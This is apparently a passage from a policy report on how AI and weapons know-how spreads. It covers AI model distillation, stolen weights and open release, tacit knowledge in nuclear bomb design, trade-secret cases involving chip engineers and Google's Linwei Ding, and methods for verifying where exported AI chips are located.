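The three agencies said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than state direction. Reuters found that Chinese policy documents encourage distillation in manufacturing but contain no instruction to distil American models. Chinese developers have also reportedly asked their regulator where the line is between ordinary use of foreign models and organised collection of their output, which they would be unlikely to do if they were carrying out government orders.

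In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Tom Uren (2026) doubted that Washington could do much about distillation, because too many people were making money from the access trade. He argued that export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, which the government lifted at the end of June, would have stopped distillation only by stopping nearly everybody from using the models. He thought acting against particular companies was more promising, but that trade relations with China would get in the way.

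The developers' defences seem to have worked better than he expected. According to Reuters' sources, they have slowed both Z.AI and Moonshot, and Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on Anthropic's Fable model, which has stronger cyber safeguards, and switched to an older Claude and another American company's model. Export controls on machine tools such as lathes have long had the same problem, because a buyer refused by one country can go to another. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, much like a small, private suppliers' group.

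How much distillation matters to Chinese AI is still disputed. The three agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy, while people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Companies that depend on distillation should fall behind as defences against it improve, but this effect will be hard to measure because Washington restricted their overseas computing power in the same months.

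### Would anyone buy stolen weights?

A broker has good reasons to sell access to a stolen model rather than its weights. Someone who buys the weights can copy and resell them, so each sale creates a competitor, and the price collapses if one buyer publishes them. A stolen model also loses value as open models improve. If it is six months ahead of the best open model, and agreeing on a deal and getting it running takes two months, the buyer gets a four-month lead.

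Open release reduces the demand for stolen weights but does not remove it. The best open models are some months behind the leading ones, and WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* found academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude for writing code even though capable Chinese models were freely available. They want a better model but don't need to own it. A transfer station sells them access to the newest version for a fraction of the official price, without their having to buy a server.

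Stolen weights would mainly attract buyers that resellers can't serve. A military unit may not want an American company to see its questions, and a criminal may want to remove a model's safeguards. Some models are not sold to the public. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models, presumably because resellers can't get accounts for them. The more developers hold back their strongest systems, the more a stolen copy would be worth. The most likely thief may be an intelligence service, which would have no reason to sell what it took.

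### Open release as proliferation

Some people treat open release as proliferation because it gives everyone a capability permanently. An armed group that downloads a model doesn't need a broker, and it can retrain the model to weaken any safeguards. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit its chemists, but a similar group can now download some of the help it needs. Anthropic adds that open release multiplies the effect of distillation, because abilities taken from a closed American model can then spread through an open Chinese one.

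Open release of AI models is legal and leaves brokers with less to sell. It also lets researchers examine a model, and lets a hospital or a small company run one without sending its data abroad. China's Commerce Ministry, which also has national champions to defend, emphasises the benefit to developing countries.

Governments have mostly accepted the argument against restricting open weights. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them, though the models it considered were far weaker than today's. The American rule of January 2025, since scrapped, would have controlled chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted any weights that were already public.

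The case for restricting a new open model depends largely on what it adds to what people can already download. A model slightly better than last month's gives a malicious user little extra help, and withholding it would deprive many others. The case is much stronger for the first open model that could give real help with a biological weapon. A government would have to identify that model before publication, and the US government has no authority over what a company in China publishes.

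## Interviews and trade-secret cases: the know-how that engineers carry

Some technical know-how was never written down, which makes it hard to steal and study. The best evidence about it comes from interviews with engineers, programmes that had someone else's plans, and court cases about people who changed jobs.

### What bomb designers could not write down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. Their everyday example of such knowledge is riding a bicycle. Most people can do it, but few can explain how, and nobody learns it from a manual.

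For "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers simulated explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), which reprints the article almost unchanged. But the programs left out some of the physics, and designers thought a prediction pretty good if the measured explosion came within 25% of it. For the rest they relied on "judgment", a feel for which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right physics background took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good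 designers.

Many of the interviewees had a motive for stressing judgment. Most of the designers opposed a ban on test explosions, and if judgment comes from watching them, a ban would destroy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. It is harder to answer the objection that most of the interviewees had worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error, and that a crude bomb may need much less judgment.

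The historical evidence concerns programmes that began with another programme's documents.

| Programme | What it started with | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | A diagram and detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs | Four years to a copy, slightly longer than the original had taken |
| Britain, 1947–52 | More than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual they wrote from memory | Five years, and a design that differed from the original |
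| Livermore, the second US laboratory, 1952–55 | Access to the data of the first laboratory, Los Alamos | Two failed tests and a disappointing third; first success in March 1955 |
| Pakistan, 1980s | A proven Chinese design, according to US officials | Several years to master part of it |

When Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. In 1944 British planners expected their whole atomic research establishment to employ fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 it employed more than 5,000.

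Livermore is a weaker example than it looks, because its designers tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The Soviet and British teams had to produce their own plutonium while they worked on the design, so the years in the table do not measure how long design alone takes. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept this and draw no numerical conclusion.

Mackenzie and Spinardi's main conclusion was that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". If nobody designed any for about two generations, the judgment needed to design them would die with the last designers. A later government would then have to reinvent the bomb instead of copying it, although it would know that a bomb was possible, which the first designers did not. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they conceded that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably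 quickly.

### Why Libya gained so little

A lack of tacit knowledge delays a programme more often than it ends one. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis called it a "show slower" because early attempts fail more often and the work costs more and takes longer.

Iran's centrifuges show how small the missing knowledge can be. According to *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007), Iran had all the materials it needed, but many of the machines became unbalanced and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually discovered that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that traces of sweat were enough to upset the balance. They had probably lost weeks of work by the time they gave the technicians gloves.

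Libya had fewer people who could solve such problems. It took about three years to successfully test one of its 20 ready-made centrifuges. Dennis doubts that anyone in the country could have used the complete plant Khan was offering, unless Khan had set up an outpost of Pakistan's weapons complex there. But the small, early purchase of centrifuges is better evidence for this explanation than the plant is, because the parts for the plant never included rotors and nobody found out whether Libyans could have run it.

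A few courses abroad could not replace a trained workforce. According to Carrigan, governments that succeed almost always use their own scientists, many of whom returned home after training in foreign laboratories. Five South African laboratory heads had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. After 1991, Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would leave for countries that wanted a bomb, but there was no mass exodus. Meanwhile, Russia was training hundreds of Iranians at its reactor sites.

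Foreign specialists have still mattered for particular problems. Karl Heinz Schaab helped Iraq with centrifuge rotors, and Dennis cites a former Soviet weapons scientist who apparently taught Iranians about detonators. Both countries had engineers who could learn from them.

### Management, imports and home-made centrifuges

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that the main obstacle lies in the buyer's own government. All seven states that began a bomb programme before 1970 succeeded, in seven years on average. Of the ten that tried later, only three succeeded, taking 17 years on average. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) give these figures in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, a discussion of Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*.

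Hymans argues that scientists work well when professional institutions protect them from politicians, and badly when their careers depend on a ruler's favour, as they did in most of the later programmes. He told Keck (2012), in *Jacques E. C. Hymans*, that Saddam Hussein's scientists split into factions that cared more about seeming to make progress than about making it. Mao's China was a dictatorship too, but its weapons scientists had some protection until the Cultural Revolution. A review published by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) credits their manager, Nie Rongzhen, who had the freedom to run the project well.

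On this view, imports help well-run programmes most, even though those programmes need them least. A badly run programme cannot absorb what it buys. The wartime American project gained a great deal from foreign scientists because it was well run.

The difference between the early and late programmes is unlikely to be luck. If chance alone had decided which seven of the 17 programmes did not succeed, all seven would have been late ones only 0.6% of the time. But other things changed besides management. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, war and inspections ended Iraq's programme, and one of the seven was Iran's, which had not finished. Two reviewers in the roundtable also had reservations. Gaurav Kampani was not convinced that meddling leaders caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to rival explanations.

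Measures of a programme's speed are also uncertain. China succeeded in about five years according to the Carnegie review, but in roughly nine by MacKenzie and Spinardi's count. Slow programmes can still succeed. In 2012 Hymans called North Korea's nuclear capability "measly"; five years later the country tested a far more powerful device, which it described as a hydrogen bomb.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argued that bomb programmes need not be so difficult. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argued that nearly every state could now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled goods. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied about 20 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries.

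Summaries of Kemp's results differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, says that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million. Libya paid Khan's network far more than that but never completed a cascade.

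Kemp and Hymans disagree less than this suggests. Kemp also thinks the hard part is running a research programme, and names Libya and possibly Iraq as countries whose institutions held them back. His list includes Italy and Sweden, where Hymans would expect engineers to do well. Kemp's cases therefore show that a competent state does not need a smuggler for basic centrifuges, but not that a badly run state can manage without one. They also cover only enrichment, whereas Hymans counts whole weapons programmes. Kemp still sees some use for export controls, mainly in keeping high-performance centrifuges scarce and hindering badly organised governments.

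The customers who most need a complete plant from a seller like Khan are those whose engineers could not build one, and they are also likely to have trouble running it. A capable customer gets more from something smaller, such as the list of suppliers that Khan gave Iran.

### Chip engineers who change employers

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers spend years adjusting temperatures, gases and timings until most of the chips on a wafer work. They record some of what they learn in recipe files, but keep the rest, such as which settings failed, only in memory.

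Hiring a competitor's engineers is usually legal, and they may use the general skill they have built up. But a specific secret that their old employer took care to protect still belongs to that employer, whether they copy it to a memory stick or remember it. Prosecutors mostly go after copied documents because copying leaves traces, so trade-secret law is weakest against tacit knowledge.

Some employers try to close the gap with non-compete agreements. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung. In 2015 Taiwan's highest court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. In 2017, after the ban had expired, he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and still had the know-how he had gained at TSMC.

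Choi Jin-seog's case in South Korea involves both people and documents. Choi, a former executive at Samsung and its rival Hynix, founded the memory-chip company Chengdu Gaozhen (CHJS) in 2020 with investment from the Chengdu city government. In September 2024 Seoul police announced that they had arrested Choi and a former Samsung researcher, whom they accused of using Samsung's process for making 20-nanometre memory chips. Police valued the process at 4.3 trillion won (about $3.2 billion). Prosecutors had already charged Choi in 2023 over an alleged plan to copy a Samsung factory in Xi'an, China, which he denied.

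The police say that CHJS produced trial wafers in April 2022, 15 months after it began building its plant, and that this normally takes four or five years. If that is right, the case contrasts sharply with Libya. Choi hired Korean engineers who had made such chips before, so the company had people who could use the alleged documents. Producing trial wafers is still far from profitable mass production. The city's investment gave a local government a stake in the company, but it does not show that officials ordered a theft.

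The Taiwanese case began in 2025, when TSMC noticed unusual access to files on its 2-nanometre process, then its most advanced. That August prosecutors charged three people, including Chen Li-ming, who had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment. Prosecutors alleged that Chen got former colleagues to supply confidential information so that Tokyo Electron could improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's business. They asked for 14 years in prison for Chen. In December they charged the subsidiary with failing to prevent the offence.

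The alleged beneficiary in those charges was one of TSMC's own suppliers, based in a friendly country. It could buy nearly anything it wanted except a rival's trade secrets, and no embargoed buyer appears in the charges.

### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The leading AI prosecution concerns chips and data centres too. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 he spent about a year copying confidential files to a personal account, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* recounts. During that time a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in China. Prosecutors said that while he was there promoting it, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

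The first indictment covered more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. The files described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* This is hardware and software for training large models, rather than model weights or instructions on what data to train on.

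In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August. Those counts required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, and the judge found too little evidence of this for the charged period, which ended in April 2023. Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme only later that year.

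Showing state direction would take much more than showing a benefit to the government, so the case offers even less support for that claim. Ding's own business plans explain most of what he did.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. He must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

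Zhisuan told potential backers that it knew Google's platform of ten thousand chips and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". The Soviet and British bomb designers had also set out to copy something that worked. Ding had the files and some experience, but he was one engineer from a very large organisation.

### Researchers who move between AI laboratories

Civil suits have dealt more directly with training methods. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to get its secrets by hiring its staff. Hiring people who know secrets is not in itself taking them, and in February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint, but let xAI amend it, because it did not adequately allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

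Most engineers who change employers are not accused of taking trade secrets. California, home to many of the leading AI laboratories, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In 2025 Meta hired a group of researchers away from OpenAI and other rivals with very large pay offers, and Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Meta's offers are some evidence that experience is scarce, since a company would have little reason to offer millions of dollars for what a graduate student could learn from published papers. But a company may also be paying for talent, or to weaken a competitor.

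Chinese laboratories do not depend entirely on people who have worked abroad. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek's case is closer to Kemp's examples of centrifuges developed at home than to Carrigan's examples of scientists returning from foreign laboratories.

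### How tacit AI training is

A method can be secret without being tacit. AI laboratories usually don't publish the exact mixture of text, code and practice problems they train their models on, but an employee could write it down in a few pages and take it with them. Knowing why a training run has started to go wrong, and whether to stop it, is harder to write down, more like the bomb designers' judgment.

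Published methods can spread fast. In January 2025, DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 model to reason by rewarding correct answers. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and colleagues reproduced the basic effect for less than $30. They used a small model and a simple number game, so they confirmed the idea but did not build a competitor to R1. DeepSeek also released R1's weights but not its training data. Outsiders can try distillation instead.

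Experience matters more in large runs, because failures there are expensive and few people have seen many of them. Two of Meta's published accounts show that recovering from failures now takes less manual work. In 2022, its engineers trained a model called OPT on 992 chips and had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. In 2024, they trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips and had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Only three needed significant manual work, and software handled the rest.

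In two years, then, much of what engineers had done by hand had become part of a program, which can be copied. Ding took software of the same general kind, for coordinating thousands of chips. Such files may be worth more to a thief than a bomb designer's notes because they already contain some of the engineers' experience. But they still have to work with the new owner's chips, network and power supply, and Google had written its software for its own hardware.

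AI training therefore seems to depend less on tacit knowledge than bomb design does. Developers can try an idea on a small model first, measure the result within hours and share the code, none of which a bomb designer can easily do. Judgment about the largest training runs remains hard to transfer, and nobody can practise it without access to an enormous number of chips, so a shortage of chips may slow the growth of know-how as well as limit what people can do with it.

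### AI systems as experienced colleagues

AI systems now do research work, which may reduce the number of experienced people a newcomer needs. Dennis gives a precedent from biology. The standard technique for copying DNA at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands", but manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that laboratories can now buy. Iraq's bomb programme, however, bought much of the modern equipment and software that earlier programmes had lacked, and a shortage of skilled staff still held it back.

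An AI research assistant is an unusual purchase because it can help its owner learn to use other equipment. It can write the software for a cluster, go through the logs of a failed run and propose the next experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude to help build its research infrastructure. If the accusation is correct, Alibaba got an engineer's labour as well as answers to train on, without hiring anyone from Anthropic. But Alibaba already employs many capable engineers, so the case is weak evidence of whether a company with none could do the same.

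Developers can cut off customers who rent access to a model, as they have tried to do with those who use a model's outputs to train their own, but they cannot withdraw an open model that someone has downloaded. By default, neither kind of model includes information about what went wrong in a laboratory's unpublished runs, because that was not in the public text used to train it. A laboratory could change this by training a model on its own code, logs and failed experiments. Anyone who then stole the weights would also get some of the engineers' know-how, even if none of them had left the laboratory.

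## Studies of what controls achieve

An export control can stop a transfer, delay it, raise its price or push the buyer to another route. Taiwanese customs officers stopped 56 of Feihu's servers, but 74 others got through via Japan and Indonesia. Chinese companies could also avoid the risk and markup of smuggling by renting chips in Malaysia. A study will therefore understate a control's effect if it counts only stopped transfers, and overstate it if it ignores other routes.

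Delay matters more for chips than for centrifuges, because a chip that arrives five years late is far behind the ones competitors are using, while a late centrifuge still enriches as much uranium as it would have on time.

### Delay and deterrence in nuclear programmes

In *Frustration and Delay* (2019), the political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argued that supply controls should get credit for delay because they frustrated and slowed nuclear weapons programmes that they did not stop. Critics often call the controls a failure because determined governments got the bomb anyway, but in Koch's view this overlooks those secondary effects.

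Pakistan's history supports the argument up to a point. France agreed in 1976 to supply a plutonium separation plant, then withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan's own plutonium-production reactor, at Khushab, did not start until 1998. But Pakistan had begun work on enrichment before France withdrew, so losing the plant blocked the plutonium route for many years but did not delay the first weapon by nearly as long. Any estimate of the delay is uncertain because nobody can observe how quickly Pakistan would have moved with French help.

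Controls may also discourage governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Nicholas Miller found that sanctions had mostly failed to halt programmes already under way, but that the threat of them had deterred other governments. Suppose 20 governments consider building a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters 15, and sanctions then stop one of the five that go ahead. Looking only at the five gives a success rate of 20%, although the policy worked on 16 of the 20. Miller studied sanctions rather than export controls, but counting only the governments that go ahead would also miss any deterrent effect of export controls.

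Critics reply that refusing to sell something encourages the buyer to make it. After the United States cut off supplies of enriched uranium in the late 1970s, Argentina secretly built an enrichment plant, which it announced in 1983. Scott Kemp, who thinks most countries could build a basic centrifuge without help, argued that policymakers rely too heavily on restricting technology, Nextgov reported. Supply controls also do not change a government's reasons for wanting a bomb.

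But home production seldom replaces imports completely. The Belfer Center points out that China, India and Pakistan all have sophisticated industries and still buy dual-use goods illicitly. Argentina's plant produced little. The effect of controls on home production of chips is hard to isolate, because China had subsidised its chip industry for years before the American controls of October 2022. Those controls have probably given Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy local chips, but restrictions on chipmaking equipment make those chips harder to produce.

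### The people who enforce chip controls

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $190 million in 2024. One officer was responsible for checking exports across Southeast Asia and Australia. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the Trump administration has requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, but even this would leave the bureau short of resources. That request is less than a fifth of what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026.

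The law makes exporters do much of the checking. Nvidia or a server maker is generally not liable when a reseller later diverts chips, unless the company knew the reseller meant to do so. If there are warning signs, such as an order too large for the buyer's business, the company must ask questions, and it may not protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. The rule is sensible, but proving what a company knew takes a long investigation.

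In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. BIS said the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit from those sales. But if a fine is exactly twice the profit, breaking the rules is still profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 50%. Prison, lost licences and damage to a company's reputation add to the deterrent, but they matter more to a large firm with lawful business to lose than to a front company set up for a few deals.

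The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026, would pay informants to make detection more likely. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a whistleblower could receive 10–30% of the resulting fines, which would be $30–90 million for a fine the size of Seagate's. This might tempt an employee who helped arrange dummy servers, but an informant would gain little from exposing a company that couldn't pay a fine.

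Successful prosecutions are weak evidence of deterrence. They show that investigators can reconstruct a scheme, and each arrest puts some people out of business, but court records don't capture resellers who turn down suspicious orders out of fear. A better test would compare black-market prices and volumes after a wave of arrests with those for similar goods that the arrests did not affect. Changes in the licensing rules in 2026 make that comparison difficult.

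Enforcement also depends on what officials want. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Commerce Department of clearing Nvidia's exports and said it had reportedly muzzled investigators looking into Megaspeed (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren is a political opponent of the administration and the claim remains unproven, but if it is true, a larger budget would not have solved the problem.

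### Nvidia's case that smuggling doesn't pay

In 2025 Nvidia called building data centres from smuggled products a "losing proposition", both technically and economically, because it provides service and support only for authorised products. This argument applies to the final buyer, but a broker can make money even if the buyer later regrets the purchase.

Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) note in *5G CATS* that an estimated $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reportedly reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. Known dealers' markups have ranged from 28% to 106%. Companies that kept paying such prices presumably thought the chips were worth having even without a service contract.

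Figures on chip failures also suggest that buyers of smuggled chips can manage without the manufacturer's support. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 10,000 smuggled chips would need 45 spares a year. Smuggled chips may fail more often after rough handling, and the manufacturer's support also includes engineers' advice. However, independent repair shops in China were already fixing banned Nvidia chips by 2025.

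Nvidia has since changed its position on whether the trade exists. Jensen Huang told senators that chips reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", in a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything. He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but had stopped selling to it after some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments were blocked.

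### How a chip can prove where it is

Modern AI chips contain a unique secret key that they can use to identify themselves. Location verification combines this key with a physical fact, that no signal travels faster than light:

1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
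3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and that the reply is not an old recording.
4. The server measures how long the exchange took and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

Light in ordinary optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 100 km. Suppose a Malaysian company says its chips are in Johor, just across the border from Singapore, and one of them replies to a landmark server in Singapore within 6 milliseconds. That chip is at most 600 km from the server. A chip in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply.

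The true distance is usually much shorter than the limit, because cables bend and the chip takes time to sign. A stricter calculation would use the speed of light in a vacuum, since radio links and hollow fibres can carry signals faster than ordinary fibre. That raises the limit to 900 km, which still rules out Hong Kong.

A slow reply proves much less about where the chip is. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Hong Kong, or in Johor behind a congested network. The verifier can repeat the test, or run it from several landmarks and keep only the area within range of all of them.

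Variation in honest replies gives a smuggler room to cheat. The smuggler can put a computer in Johor that passes each challenge along a private fibre to a chip somewhere else and sends back its genuine signature. Only the extra time gives this away. If honest replies take between 5 and 8 milliseconds and the verifier accepts anything up to 8, a fast chip can hide 3 milliseconds of extra travel, or 300 km of fibre. In general:

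hidden distance = (longest accepted time − fastest honest time) × 100 km per millisecond

A relay from Johor to Hong Kong adds about 26 milliseconds of delay, so even a rough test should detect it. Relays over short distances are harder to detect. For example, the roughly 150 km between Hanoi and the Chinese border adds only 1.5 milliseconds.

Rajaraman and colleagues tried to reduce the variation in reply times by simulating a chip with a 5G radio inside its package, so that the reply never passes through the owner's computer. On ordinary 5G, the slowest accepted reply took about 39 milliseconds longer than the fastest. With a low-latency version of 5G, the gap fell to 2.6 milliseconds, and the verifier rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. This is a design for future hardware, and the simulation had only one chip per radio cell, while a real cell might serve thousands.

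Nvidia already has a simpler tool, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. A program on the customer's servers collects data and sends it to Nvidia, and on the two newest chip generations it also checks the hardware's identity cryptographically, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the research centre CSET that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China.

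The tool's weakness is that the customer controls the server and, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, can disable or remove this kind of software. Nvidia would notice that a chip had stopped reporting, but would then need to find out why. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has announced neither penalties for refusing nor a start date. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone is thought to have imported, and the customers who installed it voluntarily probably had nothing to hide.

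### Inspections, returned chips and customer checks

Avellar and Grunewald compared ten export-checking methods that could be working within about a year. They rated each by how hard it would be for brokers, companies and state-linked buyers to evade, and by how much access it requires. The table covers eight of them and adds the main weakness of each.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
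|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Dummy servers; high cost |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive to set up | AI-generated video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staging |
| Recalling randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Swapped serial numbers |
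| Signed reply and travel time | High | Not invasive | Relays; chips that are switched off |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Hidden owners |
| Audits of cloud customers' computing use | Medium | Relatively invasive | Customers who split work between providers |

The ratings are judgements, not test results, and some look generous. Inspections get a "high" rating, although Supermicro's inspectors allegedly accepted thousands of dummies. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors check that equipment works, examine labels for tampering and confirm who is showing them round; one of the Supermicro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

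Avellar and Grunewald estimate that location checks would cost under $1 million for developing the chip software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for running the landmark servers. Even the top of that range is less than 3% of the budget requested for BIS. But a chip cannot respond to a check while it is packed in a crate, so location checks would have missed Feihu's servers in transit.

In a chip recall, BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24–48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. By Epoch AI's count, around 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported chips were missing from its known sites. Ten random requests would have had a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. The method needs a register of who owns every chip, and embassy staff who can recognise a fake. A smuggler could still return a chip before the deadline, since a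 flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours. But they would have to find the right chip among thousands and get it out of China quickly, and would probably fail if the requests kept coming.

Customer checks are the only method here that can prevent a sale rather than detect its consequences. An exporter collects the names of a buyer's owners and directors, compares them with sanctions lists and looks for links in company records. These checks would catch careless buyers but might have done little about Company-1, which allegedly ordered servers in its own name with help from inside the manufacturer.

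The methods raise different privacy objections. Inspectors and cameras may reveal a data centre's layout or its customers. A travel-time check reveals only a chip's rough location, not what it is computing. Buyers may still fear that anyone who can query a chip from abroad could also switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any. A chip that only answers location requests does not need an off switch, but buyers have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it doesn't have one.

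Controls also burden honest customers. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told CRN that the new safeguards were useful but might end up "vilifying an entire region". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that his customers had already passed background checks and now face more compliance requirements. Rudometkin was willing to use Nvidia's tool if it helped them get approval.

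### The Chip Security Act

American law does not yet require location checks on exported chips, but the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before export, using "feasible and appropriate" techniques, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. Companies would also have to report credible signs of diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

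The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. By November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators had made few changes. As of 5 December 2026, both chambers still have to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for over half a century, so the Act will probably become law soon.

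Eastland describes the current version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Location tracking that uses a signed reply with a travel-time limit is hard to fake, but an inventory may be little more than a list that the customer fills in. The requirement's effect will therefore depend largely on which methods the Commerce Department accepts.

An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and perhaps technically impossible. Nvidia's decision to require its own tool weakens the claim that tracking is impossible. The objection that it is untested still has some merit, because researchers have tried only a rudimentary travel-time system on H100s, and nobody has shown how well it would work against a smuggler who knows about it.

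### Renting chips abroad

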